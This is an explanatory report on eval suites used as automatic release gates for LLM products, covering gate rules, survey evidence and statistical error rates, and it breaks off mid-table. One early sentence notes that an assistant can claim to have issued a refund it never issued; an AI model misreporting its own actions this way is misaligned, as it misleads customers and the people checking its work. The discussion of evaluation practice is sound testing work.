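# Eval suites as automatic release gates and the pressures they put on measurement

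## What a release gate is and how it decides

A release gate is a rule that automatically blocks a software change when its test results don't meet a stated condition. Software teams relied on such gates well before language models. When a developer proposes a change, a server runs the tests, and the gate blocks the change until they pass. Machine-learning teams then built gates around statistical scores. In TFX, a toolkit for machine-learning pipelines, one component scores a newly trained model and an earlier approved model on the same data. According to TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component*, the component marks the new model as "blessed" for production only if it meets the developer's criteria relative to the old one. Teams that build products on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now use gates too, and call their tests evals.

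A release gate uses the same eval scores to measure how good the product is and to decide whether someone's work ships that day. Anyone who wants the work to ship therefore has a reason to care about the score itself, apart from the quality it represents.

### Evals, suites and baselines

An eval is a test of an AI system, made up of inputs, a way to grade the outputs, and a score. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it in nearly the same words. A case is one input with its grading rule. A team's eval suite is the set of evals it runs together on a candidate change.

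Some grading needs only ordinary code, such as a script that checks the database for a refund a customer requested. This is a better check than reading the reply, since an assistant can say it issued a refund when it didn't. Other qualities, such as tone and clarity, allow too many good answers for a script to list, so teams use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the output against written criteria and returns a verdict. Judges are flexible, but the same judge can return different verdicts on the same answer, and Anthropic advises teams to calibrate them against human experts.

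A score is of little use to a gate without a baseline, the version whose scores the team compares with the candidate's. The comparison works only if the cases and the grading stay the same. Langfuse's *Experiments in CI/CD*, the manual for one of the tools that run these gates, therefore tells teams to review a new baseline whenever they change the grader. OpenAI (2026) gave a similar warning in its June notice that it was winding down its Evals product and recommending Promptfoo, an open-source tool. It said that teams that rebuild a grader in Promptfoo should validate it before relying on it for regression decisions.

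A regression is a behaviour that worked before a change and works less well after it. Teams use regression evals to check that the system still does what it already did well, and capability evals to measure progress on what it doesn't yet do reliably. Anthropic expects regression evals to pass nearly 100% of the time and capability evals to start with low pass rates, and suggests moving a capability eval into the regression suite once the system has mastered it. Release gates mostly check for regressions. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), two Google engineers, write in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* that a suite is mainly there to give confidence that a new prompt, tool or model did not make the system worse overall, and that celebrating a 2% gain is secondary.

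### Why a team would want one

A unit test runs a piece of code on a fixed input and checks that it returns the expected output. A prompt is the set of standing instructions that a product sends to the model with each user's message. Editing one line of it can change every answer the product gives, while every unit test still passes because the surrounding code is the same. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) names three kinds of regression that unit tests miss: a drifting persona, subtle safety violations, and claims without supporting evidence.

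Harmful edits can look like tidying. In training material for its coding agent, Anthropic describes the case of an insurer whose instruction file for the agent says not to log the contents of requests and responses, because they can hold personal data. Someone trims the file to keep it under a page and drops that line, which seems redundant because another safeguard already keeps fields tagged as personal out of the logs. The eval suite then runs the agent on an old task, adding debug logging to a page that shows claim status. The agent logs the whole response, including an untagged free-text field with a customer's name and phone number. It passes four of the eval's five checks, but failing the fifth blocks the merge, and the line is restored.

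Anthropic has reported a real case. In April 2026 it added a short instruction to keep replies brief to the prompt for Claude Code, its coding product. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, but a broader set of evals later showed a 3% drop on one of them. The company removed the instruction four days after shipping it, then committed to running a broad suite of evals on every change to that prompt.

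### One edit, from proposal to merge

For example, the team behind an online shop's customer-support assistant might keep a suite of 200 cases covering refunds, cancellations and hand-overs to human staff. The current version passes 180 of them, a baseline pass rate of 90%. The gate blocks any change that lowers this rate by more than 2 percentage points. Each case is worth half a point, so a candidate needs at least 176 passes (88%) to get through.

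A product manager wants shorter replies, so she adds a line to the prompt telling the model to answer in under 60 words. She opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her edit into the main version of the code. A continuous-integration server, which runs checks on each proposed change, detects that the prompt file differs and starts the eval job. The sample configuration in Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* likewise runs on any pull request that changes the folder of prompts. The job combines the new prompt with the same model and code, sends this candidate the 200 customer messages, records the replies and actions, and grades each one.

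Suppose 174 cases pass. That is 87%, three points below the baseline, so the script ends with an error and the code-hosting site GitHub shows a failed check beside the pull request. If the team has marked the check as required, GitHub blocks the merge. The manager reads the failed cases and finds that the shorter replies leave out the deadline for returning goods. She adds an exception for deadlines and runs the suite again. This time 179 cases pass, and the change merges. The two scores alone can't show whether her fix produced all five extra passes or some happened by chance, because language models can answer the same message differently on each run.

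How automatic a gate is also depends on its settings. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that, by default, administrators can merge despite a failed check, and a required check that the server skipped counts as satisfied. Langfuse warns of a similar problem inside the eval job, where the score goes up if the grader crashes on a hard case and the script drops that case from the total. Its manual tells teams to treat missing results as failures.

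### Where a gate can sit

A bad change is easiest to stop at the pull request, because nobody else has built on it yet. But LLM calls cost money and take time, so teams keep the suite there small and run larger ones less often. Google's *Run evaluations*, a guide for web developers, recommends 10 to 30 inputs with code-based checks on every merge, plus about 30 more that an LLM judge grades. Before a major deployment, it recommends a fixed set of about 1,000 inputs. It then recommends testing each release candidate on another 1,000, drawn at random from a large unseen pool.

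A gate on pull requests runs only when someone proposes a change, so it can miss other causes of changed behaviour. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a product's behaviour can shift with no visible change to its code when a model provider releases a new version or an editor updates the documents that an assistant searches. Scheduled runs can catch some of these shifts. In Anthropic's example, the insurer's suite runs every night as well as on every edit to the agent's configuration.

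Gates can also operate after release. In a gradual rollout, a team gives the new version to a small share of users and widens the share only while its measures hold up. After the Claude Code episode, Anthropic said it would add gradual rollouts and waiting periods for any change that might trade away some of the model's intelligence. Automatic rollback goes a step further: a rule restores the previous version when live measures fall past a limit. Live traffic shows what users really do, but it arrives without an answer key, so these later gates have to lean on LLM judges and on indirect signs such as complaints. (Maiorano's framework has an outcome named ROLLBACK, but it means rejecting a build before release.)

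### Four rules for blocking

The simplest rule is a fixed floor. Sample scripts from both Promptfoo and Langfuse fail the change when the score is under 95%. A floor needs no baseline, so it doesn't catch a decline that stays above it. If the shop's team used a floor of 85%, a candidate at 86% would merge with eight fewer passes than the version it replaces.

The shop's actual rule compares the candidate with the baseline and allows a limited drop. Statisticians call the largest acceptable drop a non-inferiority margin. If every merged version becomes the next baseline, three successive changes can each lose two points and take the assistant from 90% to 84% without a single block. Langfuse advises teams to keep a baseline that a person has reviewed and never to generate it from the candidate under test. It also describes a stricter rule that blocks a candidate if it fails any case that passed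 in the approved baseline. An average can miss such a failure, because a candidate that fixes two cases and breaks one scores higher than the baseline.

An average can also hide a drop in one category. Suppose 20 of the shop's cases test whether the assistant hands an upset customer to a human, and the baseline passes 18 of them. A candidate that passes only 12 of those but gains four cases elsewhere scores 178 out of 200, or 89%, and merges. A separate minimum for each category would block it. Maiorano's gate for a marketing assistant sets five minimums: 80% of tasks completed, 90% of research conversations with their context intact, 95% of safety tests passed, 80% of answers that need a source citing one, and 95% of responses arriving within 15 seconds. In a sample report in Microsoft's *Integrate evaluations into GitHub Actions*, a candidate scores 4.25 for groundedness and 4.10 for relevance,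 but the whole change fails because its 3.45 for coherence is too low.

Zero tolerance applies where even one failure is unacceptable. In Google's sample code, a toxic output sets the score of its case to zero, however good the rest of the output is. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) treats policy breaches, such as asking a customer for a password, as grounds for blocking a release whatever its overall score. Maiorano tested this rule by removing the safety instructions from a prompt that routes support tickets. The share of tickets that met the policy fell by 97 percentage points on one dataset and 93 on another, and the gate blocked the change both times. This confirms that the mechanism works, though almost any rule would have caught a fault that large. The drawback of zero tolerance is that a single unlucky answer can block a harmless change.

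Teams often combine these rules, and some add a third outcome between blocking and passing. *AgentAssay* (2026), for example, defines a gate that sends a change to a person when the run is statistically inconclusive or the suite covers too little of the system.

### Two ways to be wrong

Whatever the rule, a gate can err in two directions.

| | Gate lets the change through | Gate blocks the change |
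|---|---|---|
| **Change is harmless** | Correct pass | False block |
| **Change is harmful** | False pass | Correct block |

False blocks are easier to notice than false passes. When the gate wrongly blocks a change, someone who knows the change well finds out immediately and has good reason to complain. A false pass looks like a correct one until users notice a problem, and even then the team may never trace the problem to that change. A team that adjusts its gate in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen it. How often the shop's gate makes each error can be calculated from the 200 cases and how much the score varies between runs of an unchanged system.

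Using scores this way creates four pressures. The first is on coverage, meaning how much of the important behaviour the suite tests. A team may drop an eval that is slow, costly or erratic even when it tests something important. The second is tuning. A developer whose change is blocked can keep editing it until the score recovers, and Google warns that a prompt adjusted daily to pass the same tests will come to fit those tests and fail in the real world. The third is noise. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent's test can pass on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking pull requests on single runs, which leaves teams to choose between rerunning the test, averaging the results and ignoring the failure. The fourth is on thresholds, because the people who set them usually consider how much work they will hold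 up. Maiorano set the floor for completed tasks at 80% when the system normally managed 92 to 95%, partly so that development could continue.

Developers of the most advanced models also use evals when deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release, but people make those decisions, which are a separate subject.

Direct evidence on how well eval gates work is thin. OpenAI says of evals built for a particular product that "definitive processes have yet to emerge". *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), which examined the code repositories of AI agents, found mostly conventional regression tests and much less systematic testing of what is specific to agents. The available evidence is of several kinds, which support different conclusions. Written guidance records what companies recommend, which may not be what they do. Statistical theory gives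 exact error rates if its assumptions hold. Experiments can isolate a cause, but usually in an artificial setting. Ordinary software test suites have a long record of real use, but the code they test mostly behaves the same way each time it runs. A case study examines one gate closely, and incident reports describe only the failures that a company found and chose to publish.

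## Written guidance and surveys: which evals are allowed to block a release

AI developers mostly advise that a blocking eval should test something the system already does reliably, but they disagree about how strict the block should be. In the training material for its coding agent, Anthropic suggests that a team collect 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work, each with its accepted outcome, and run them on every change to the agent's configuration. The sample gate blocks the merge unless every eval passes, though Anthropic adds that a team may set a lower threshold for a suite of this size. Google expects a 100% pass rate on both of the sets it recommends running before a merge, including the 30 or so cases that an LLM judge grades. If a case fails, Google advises developers to "Stop and fix it." Its example is an app that picks colours and writes a motto for a company's website, tested with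 8 ordinary requests, 16 awkward ones (typos, missing details) and 6 malicious or unethical ones.

Mullen and Gunderman prefer to run evals in large batches and watch the pass rate over time, so that ordinary variation doesn't halt work. However, a bad change may already be in the product by the time it shows up in the trend. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), a primer for business leaders, says that evals can help decide when a system is ready to launch, but it names no pass rate and doesn't separate blocking evals from others. Most of its advice is about an earlier step, in which experts and engineers should review 50 to 100 early outputs, sort the errors into types, and agree on a set of reference answers.

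Whether a 100% rule is workable depends on how consistent the system is. If each of 30 cases passes 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 30 will pass in only about 74% of runs, so the gate will block a harmless change roughly one time in four. A team can respond by loosening the rule, rerunning the failures, or changing what the suite tests by keeping only the cases that almost never fail by chance.

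### Unstable evals lose the power to block

The *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide* for Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent for the command line, has developers label each eval as one that always passes, usually passes or usually fails. After at least three local runs, a new eval starts as "usually passes", and it moves to "always passes" once nightly results show that it is stable. Only the "always passes" evals run when someone proposes a change. In a March 2026 discussion (Gemini CLI, 2026), the engineer who set this up acknowledged that the checks would not catch changes that break the other evals, and hoped to stabilise as many evals as possible so that they could run by default.

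Teams also downgrade evals so that they no longer block changes. In February 2026 Gemini CLI downgraded an eval whose result varied from run to run. Days later it downgraded every eval of the feature that saves facts to the agent's memory, and the review comment gave the reason as "preventing flaky tests from blocking the main CI pipeline". From then on, a change that broke the memory feature could merge without failing an eval. The team kept the evals, and Gemini CLI's *Release confidence strategy* has a person check a dashboard of eval results before promoting a release. But a drop in those results stops the release only if that person notices it and decides to act.

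This mechanism is documented, at least in one project. Software companies have long "quarantined" flaky tests in a similar way. A flaky test of ordinary code often means that the test is faulty, but when a language model gets mixed results, the eval may be sound and the product unreliable. Anthropic notes that an agent might succeed on 90% of attempts at one task and 50% at another. For products whose users expect the same behaviour every time, it suggests measuring the chance that several attempts in a row all succeed. An agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. A customer would call that a defect, so a team that demotes every eval with mixed results will demote some that have found real defects.

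### Hard-to-grade qualities and unfinished abilities stay out

Gemini CLI's rules also limit what an eval can test. Its validator rejects any case that doesn't check at least one tool call, an action such as reading a file or searching the web, and the guide advises against checking the wording of the final answer because wording varies. These rules make evals steadier, but they also exclude any case that only checks whether the agent explained itself clearly.

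Other evidence is less direct. OpenAI accepts that some qualities are difficult or impossible to measure, and warns that scoring rubrics can give too much weight to superficial things. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build LLM products. One participant, from a maker of case-management software, recalled colleagues giving up on relevance as too hard to measure. The group settled on groundedness, which asks whether the customer's own documents support the answer, because it was the measure people "were rejecting the least". A gate can't act on a quality that the team has never scored, though applying this account to gates is an inference, since nobody in it was choosing evals for one.

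Teams can keep such qualities in the blocking set if they put in the work. Google's pre-merge set includes a judge's verdict on whether a motto suits the brand. For each case, Google recommends giving the judge a separate description of the behaviour to look for and the mistakes that testers and users have seen. It admits that these descriptions take a lot of effort to maintain.

Capability evals stay out of the gate because their pass rates start low, so a rule that every eval must pass would block every change from the first day. This explanation is an inference, and it applies only under that rule. Anthropic documents the separation with the example of Descript, a video-editing company that regularly runs one suite to benchmark quality and another to test for regressions. A gate that compares each candidate with a baseline could include a capability eval, but its results would be erratic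 because scores vary most between runs when success and failure are about equally likely.

Leaving these evals out lets some regressions through. Suppose the shop's assistant can untangle 40% of orders that were split across several deliveries, and a prompt edit cuts that to 25%. The edit still merges, because the assistant never did the task well enough for its eval to join the regression suite. The gate protects an ability only after its eval has moved into that suite, when the assistant already succeeds at the task almost every time.

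### Suites shrink for speed and grow after incidents

Google advises developers to save time and money by running only the evals that bear on a change. Someone who edits the code that generates colours should run the contrast checks but can skip the judge that looks for toxic language. Anthropic says some teams may prefer to run evals on a fixed schedule instead of on every change. This guidance shows the pressure to let only a few evals block a release. The effect on coverage has to be inferred, but coverage probably suffers when teams change prompts, because it's hard to know in advance which evals are relevant. The shop manager's instruction to keep replies short made the assistant leave out the deadline for returning goods. A team that had run only its length and tone evals would have merged that change.

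A small suite also suits a young product better than a mature one. Anthropic argues for starting with 20 to 50 tasks because early changes tend to have large, obvious effects, which a few cases can detect. Later changes have smaller effects and may need larger and harder evals, but by then the team may be used to a gate that finishes in a few minutes.

Failures also become new eval cases. In Anthropic's course, the team responsible for a production incident writes an eval for it, which stays in the suite permanently. Google recommends adding production failures to the test data, and Mullen and Gunderman suggest building the first eval around a recent mistake by the agent.

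This is sensible, since a fault that has happened once may well happen again. But the suite gradually becomes a record of the failures that people noticed and reported. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, so a mild fault that annoys thousands of people may never become a case. Incidents can also skew the suite in one direction. When Anthropic built evals for web search in its Claude app, it found that it had to test both questions where the model should search and questions it should answer from memory. An agent tested only on the first kind could end up searching for almost everything. If customers complain about outdated answers but never about needless searches, a suite built from their complaints will test only the first kind.

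Cases that always pass pile up too. Anthropic's course warns that cases stop distinguishing good versions from bad ones as models improve, so teams must add new ones. The old cases are still useful in a regression suite, where a case that has passed 500 times can fail when someone breaks the feature. But they can weaken a gate that uses an overall percentage. The shop's gate, which allows a drop of 2 points from 180 passes out of 200, blocked a candidate that passed 174. If the shop adds 100 easy cases that every version passes, the baseline becomes 280 out of 300, the same 2 points allow a loss of six cases, and the candidate passes 274 and merges. This dilution follows from the arithmetic; no source describes it. Separate thresholds for each category would limit it.

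### Choosing blocking evals by risk

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, start from the failures that would be unacceptable in a product. They mainly worry about hosted models, which a provider can change while keeping the version name customers see. They cite earlier research in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023.

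Their method begins with a "production contract", a list of measurable rules for the model's behaviour in one application. The team then writes test prompts for each category of risk, runs each prompt several times, and records the results with the model's name and the time. A gate compares each category's results with that category's own threshold. If any category falls short, the gate blocks the update and people review it. They might rewrite the prompt, change the workflow or switch to a fallback.

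The worked example is an assistant that writes server code. Code that queries a database must pass more than 95% of its tests, plus some mandatory tests. JSON output must follow the formatting rules 100% of the time, and security audits must find no violations. Zhou proposes a similar scheme for regulated software, matching six categories of risk to types of test.

This differs from Gemini CLI, where an eval has to prove stable before it can block. Under Chishti and colleagues' scheme, an important eval can still block if its results vary, because the threshold applies to a rate over repeated runs. The team has to pay for those runs and decide what rate to accept.

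The authors tried the idea by hand with 25 prompts covering authentication, data validation and structured output such as JSON. They entered the prompts into the web interface for seven of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each prompt 3 to 5 times. Code for authentication and database queries was consistent across models, but the JSON results varied. Two newer models failed tasks that involved processing lists, another wrapped its output in extra data, and one wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. An overall score could have hidden these failures, which is a fair argument for scoring categories separately.

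The trial shows very little about how well a gate works. Nothing was automatic, and there was no live product whose users could later confirm whether a block was right. The samples are also too small for the example thresholds. If the 25 prompts split evenly, each category has about eight, or 40 runs at most, so a rule of "more than 95%" depends on whether the model fails once or twice. In one case, a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. The researchers suspect a silent change by the provider but acknowledge that normal randomness can look the same.

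Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds were "intuitive" and not statistically calibrated. They based their prompts on the failures they expected, and had no principled way to tell how much of the important behaviour the prompts covered. They also leave open how many runs are enough. Moreover, a gate can't block a change that the team doesn't control. When a provider silently updates a model, customers are already using the new version, so the gate can only alert the team and trigger the fallback.

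### What surveys say about practice

A search found no surveys from 2025 or 2026 on how many teams gate releases on evals or how they set thresholds. The closest studies cover evaluation in general.

The largest survey is *Measuring Agents in Production* by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). They received 306 valid responses and analysed the 86 that described agents in production or pilot use. They advertised the survey at events and on social media, so it has no response rate, and they caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. Every question was optional, and only 31 respondents with deployed agents answered the one on evaluation methods. Of those 31, 74% used human review, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used rule-based checks. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams. Fifteen had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs and relied on user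 feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. A gate of the kind Anthropic and Google describe needs a curated task set, so at most five of the 20 teams were equipped to run one.

*AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of a different group, 27 companies with AI products. Of these, 63% had low confidence that a model update improved their product. About a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. Because the sample is so small, each company shifts the results by nearly 4 percentage points.

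*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), an older survey at Microsoft, reports emailing 12,878 employees and receiving 332 responses, a rate of under 3%. Of those responses, 182 concerned LLM products. The researchers expected a low response rate because they couldn't tell who worked on LLM features and wrote to anyone who had contributed to a repository containing LLM code. According to van der Maden and colleagues' summary of the results, 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms and 46.5% chose their metrics ad hoc.

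Van der Maden and colleagues' own interviews, held between February and May 2025, come closest to addressing thresholds. They recruited 19 people through professional networks, social media and conferences, too limited a sample to show how common any problem is, but the interviews illustrate how teams fail to turn a score into a decision. Thirteen participants struggled to define what to measure or what counts as good, including whether a score of 40% was good or bad. The participant whose team chose groundedness asked what would happen if the score was 0.5, and whether the company would withdraw the product. No one answered, and the most the engineers offered was to "monitor for trends". Another participant said that when evaluators found problems late in development, colleagues launched anyway and promised to deal with them later.

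An automatic gate can't run until someone sets a numeric pass threshold, but that threshold may not reflect much thought. One of Google's command-line tools for testing agents defaults to 0.8, so a team that never changes the setting will use 0.8 whether it is building a recipe finder or a medical records assistant.

Inspecting public repositories avoids relying on self-reports. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examines a coding-agent project with more than 300 automated tests, none of which measured how well the agent did representative coding work or limited how much text it processed. Some releases passed every check but made the agent less effective or less efficient. The researchers don't claim that the missing evals were the only cause. Other developers do run such checks. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a pipeline that benchmarks a coding agent and flags statistically significant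 differences from a reference version.

Gemini CLI's records show one project following a version of the published advice and the compromises it made to do so. Neither those records nor the surveys establish whether the advice works. Anthropic's course suggests checking this by comparing the regressions that evals catch before a merge with those that turn up later in the incident tracker, but it gives no results from such a comparison.

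## Statistical theory: how often one gate decision is wrong

If a team knows how many cases its suite has, how reliably each one passes, and where the gate's threshold lies, it can estimate how often the gate will err by chance. It doesn't need a record of past releases.

### Two sources of chance

Suppose the shop's assistant scores 90%. That score could have been different for two reasons. The model might have answered some of the same messages differently on another run, or the team might have written another 200 cases that were just as suitable but slightly harder. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise. To illustrate data noise, Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A answers 50 correctly and model B 52. Even if both models always repeat their answers, B isn't reliably better, because another 100 questions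 could easily reverse that gap.

Which kind of noise matters depends on the claim. If the shop wants to know whether an edit changed performance on its 200 cases, only run-to-run noise counts, since both versions faced the same cases. If it wants to claim that customers will get worse answers, it has to treat the cases as a sample of what customers ask, so the noise from sampling cases counts too. Wang argues that most evals serve this wider claim. A regression gate is partly an exception, because a team often adds a case to protect one specific behaviour, such as stating the deadline for returns.

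The wider claim also assumes that the cases are a random sample of real use. A suite built from incidents and complaints isn't one, and the formulas below can't correct for that.

### The 200-case gate

The shop's gate blocks a candidate that loses more than 2 points, which means five or more cases out of 200. Assume first that every case passes with probability 0.9 on each run, independently of the others. The number of passes in one run then has a variance of 200 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18. The gate compares two runs, one for each version, so the variances add to 36 and the standard deviation of the difference is √36 = 6 cases, or 3 points. The 2-point drop the gate allows is therefore smaller than the typical difference due to chance.

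Under these assumptions, the gate blocks an unchanged prompt about 23% of the time. Counts are whole numbers, so the cut-off lies at 4.5 cases, or 0.75 standard deviations. The gate catches a true drop of 2 points about 47% of the time and a true drop of 5 points (ten more failed conversations in every 200) about 80% of the time.

The 23% is an average over lucky and unlucky baselines. If the team stores one baseline run and reuses it, the luck of that run affects every later decision. Suppose the stored run passed 184 cases, one standard deviation above its true average of 180. Candidates then need 180 passes, and the gate blocks an unchanged prompt about 44% of the time. If the stored run passed 176 cases, the gate blocks an unchanged prompt about 3% of the time.

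Real cases aren't equally reliable. Suppose 160 of them always pass and the other 40 pass half the time. An average run still passes 180, but only 40 cases vary, so the variance of one run is 40 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √20, about 4.5 cases, and the false-block rate falls to about 16%. If 180 cases always passed and 20 always failed, the gate would never block an unchanged prompt.

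All three suites have the same 90% pass rate, so the team can't tell from the score how noisy its gate is. It has to rerun an unchanged version to find out. If the cases vary independently, noise is greatest when they are all equally reliable, which makes 23% the upper limit for this gate. Cases that tend to fail together, perhaps because they depend on the same search tool, can push the rate above that limit. Noise on a similar scale has been measured in practice. In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) reran an unchanged model on 150 maths problems and found gaps of 3 points or more in 22% of comparisons.

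### Comparing the versions case by case

The shop's rule compares totals and ignores which cases changed. Suppose the baseline passes 180 cases and the candidate 174. The candidate may have broken six cases and fixed none, or it may have broken 16 and fixed 10. Both give the same totals, but the first is much stronger evidence of harm.

McNemar's test, from 1947, uses this. It ignores cases that both versions pass or both fail and counts only the breaks and fixes. If the edit made no difference, each changed case is as likely to be a break as a fix. Six breaks and no fixes is then as likely as six heads in a row, which is 1 in 64, or 1.6%. Under the same assumption, the probability of at least 16 breaks among 26 changed cases is 16%, so that result is only weak evidence that the edit made things worse.

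Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply a one-sided version of the test to language models that engineers have altered to run more efficiently. In one trial at Amazon, they ran part of a small Llama model's computation at lower numerical precision and compared it with the original on 25,282 questions. The altered model scored 0.79 points lower. Chance alone would produce a drop that large about twice in 100,000 comparisons, yet a rule that tolerates drops of up to 2 points would have missed it. The test shows only that the drop is real, so the team still has to decide whether it is large enough to matter.

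Case-by-case comparison also keeps easy cases from diluting the result, as they do under a percentage rule, because McNemar's test ignores cases that both versions pass. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing cases whose results are unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times on a large benchmark and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the benchmark almost in half but kept 86–89% of the changes they had seen in two altered models.

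This makes sense for a loss of precision, which disturbs all the answers slightly. But it would be risky for a gate on prompt edits, because an edit can break something that has never failed before.

### More runs and more cases

Much current advice on noise in evals goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at Anthropic. Miller treats the questions in an eval as random draws from a much larger imaginary pool. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is:

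(variance between questions + variance between answers ÷ K) ÷ n

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. Miller recommends reporting it with every score, comparing models question by question, and working out in advance how many questions a comparison needs. Comparing question by question helps because the same questions are usually hard for both models, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the variation between questions.

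Answering each question several times reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the answers. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, answering every question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions were sampled.

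This limit does not apply to a gate that measures performance only on its own cases. If the shop runs each version three times and compares the averages, false blocks fall from 23% to 11% when all cases are equally reliable, and from 16% to 5% in the suite with 160 steady cases. With equally reliable cases, the chance of catching a 5-point drop rises from 80% to 94%. The chance of catching a 2-point drop stays near half because the threshold is also 2 points, so the measured drop falls above or below it about equally often, however precise the measurement.

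Wang shows that pairing and averaging together make much smaller differences between models detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two typical models must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Either pairing or averaging alone reduces this threshold to about 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, to get steadier scores with less compute. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test, and it can turn variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions, which repeating each question can't remove. For example, a question the model got right 55% of the time may become one it always gets right, and one it got right 45% of the time may become one it always gets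 wrong.

More cases reduce both kinds of noise, but a small drop takes a lot of them. To detect a fall from 90% to 87%, each version needs about:

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.87 × 0.13) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,400 cases

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching the drop (80% power). The formula assumes independent cases and does not account for pairing. If only 10% of the cases change result between the two versions, a paired test needs just under 700 cases. Because the drop is squared in the formula, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many cases. With 200 cases, one run per version and the same error rates, the shop can reliably detect only drops of about 8 points or more.

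Miller's own example requires 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. It uses a two-sided test and assumes no noise between answers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But both are far above the 20 to 50 tasks that Anthropic suggests for a young product.

Related cases can also give less information than the same number of independent ones. DROP, a reading-comprehension eval, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error tripled. If the shop's 200 cases were 40 customer problems, each worded five ways, they might give little more information than 40 cases.

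### The objection about small suites

Miller draws a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. This relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this approximation fails for suites with fewer than a few hundred cases, where the intervals are usually too narrow.

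In simulated evals with a preset true pass rate, intervals that should have contained that rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time with 100 cases. The intervals were less reliable with smaller suites, including in paired comparisons.

The shop would run into this problem with its separate minimum for handing upset customers to a human, where the baseline passes 18 of the 20 cases. The bell-curve method puts the true rate between 77% and an impossible 103%. The Wilson interval, a formula that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single pass rate, gives 70% to 97%. If all 20 cases passed, the bell-curve interval would shrink to exactly 100%, as though failure were impossible, while the Wilson interval would run from 84% to 100%.

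The researchers also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumption about which pass rates are plausible and update it with the results. Their main simulations give this method some advantage, because the researchers drew the true pass rates from the same even spread that the method assumes. In tests with other spreads, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the bell-curve ones.

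Most of Miller's advice still holds despite this objection. Teams can still pair results, repeat runs and plan the size of a suite, and the coin-toss form of McNemar's test doesn't use a bell curve. The objection also doesn't change the error rates of the shop's main gate, where an exact calculation also gives 23% false blocks. It matters most for teams that split a suite into small categories and let each category block a release.

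### Many checks and second chances

Each category with its own minimum score adds another chance of a false block. If a gate has 20 independent checks and each wrongly fails a harmless change 1% of the time, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The chance is lower if the checks tend to fail together.

The usual correction, known as the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate among the checks. To keep false blocks to 5% overall, each of the 20 checks may wrongly fail a change only 0.25% of the time. Blocking a change then requires stronger evidence on each check, so the gate is more likely to miss harm in a single category. Kübler and colleagues compare other ways of combining results from several tasks. Pooling all the cases works best when a drop is spread across the tasks, and testing the largest drop works best when only one task has got worse.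 A team that doesn't know which to expect can run both, but this produces more false alarms.

Another common way to reduce false blocks is to rerun a failed case and accept any pass. A healthy case that passes 99% of the time will fail three times in a row once in a million attempts. But a case that a fault breaks half the time will still pass within three tries with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, so reruns hide the intermittent faults that language models tend to have.

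Rerunning the whole gate has the same effect. Suppose the shop reruns both versions after a block and merges the change if any of three attempts passes. With equally reliable cases, false blocks fall from 23% to about 1%, but the chance of catching a 5-point drop falls from 80% to 51%. Averaging three runs requires no more runs than three attempts, and it lowers false blocks to 11% while raising the chance of catching the drop to 94%. Developers who edit and resubmit a blocked change also get new chances to pass, and repeated use of the same cases causes further errors.

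### "No drop found" and "shown to be safe"

A gate can block a change only when there is good evidence of harm, or it can block it unless there is good evidence that any harm is small. When the evidence is unclear, the first rule lets the change through and the second, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test, blocks it.

If the shop runs each version once on 200 equally reliable cases, the first rule would block the candidate only when it passes at least 10 fewer cases than the baseline, since smaller drops occur too often by chance. The second rule would allow a release only when the results rule out a true drop of more than 2 points. Chance could favour the candidate by almost 5 points, so the candidate must beat the baseline by about 3 points, or six cases. The table gives the share of changes that each rule blocks.

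| Rule | Unchanged prompt | True 2-point drop | True 5-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
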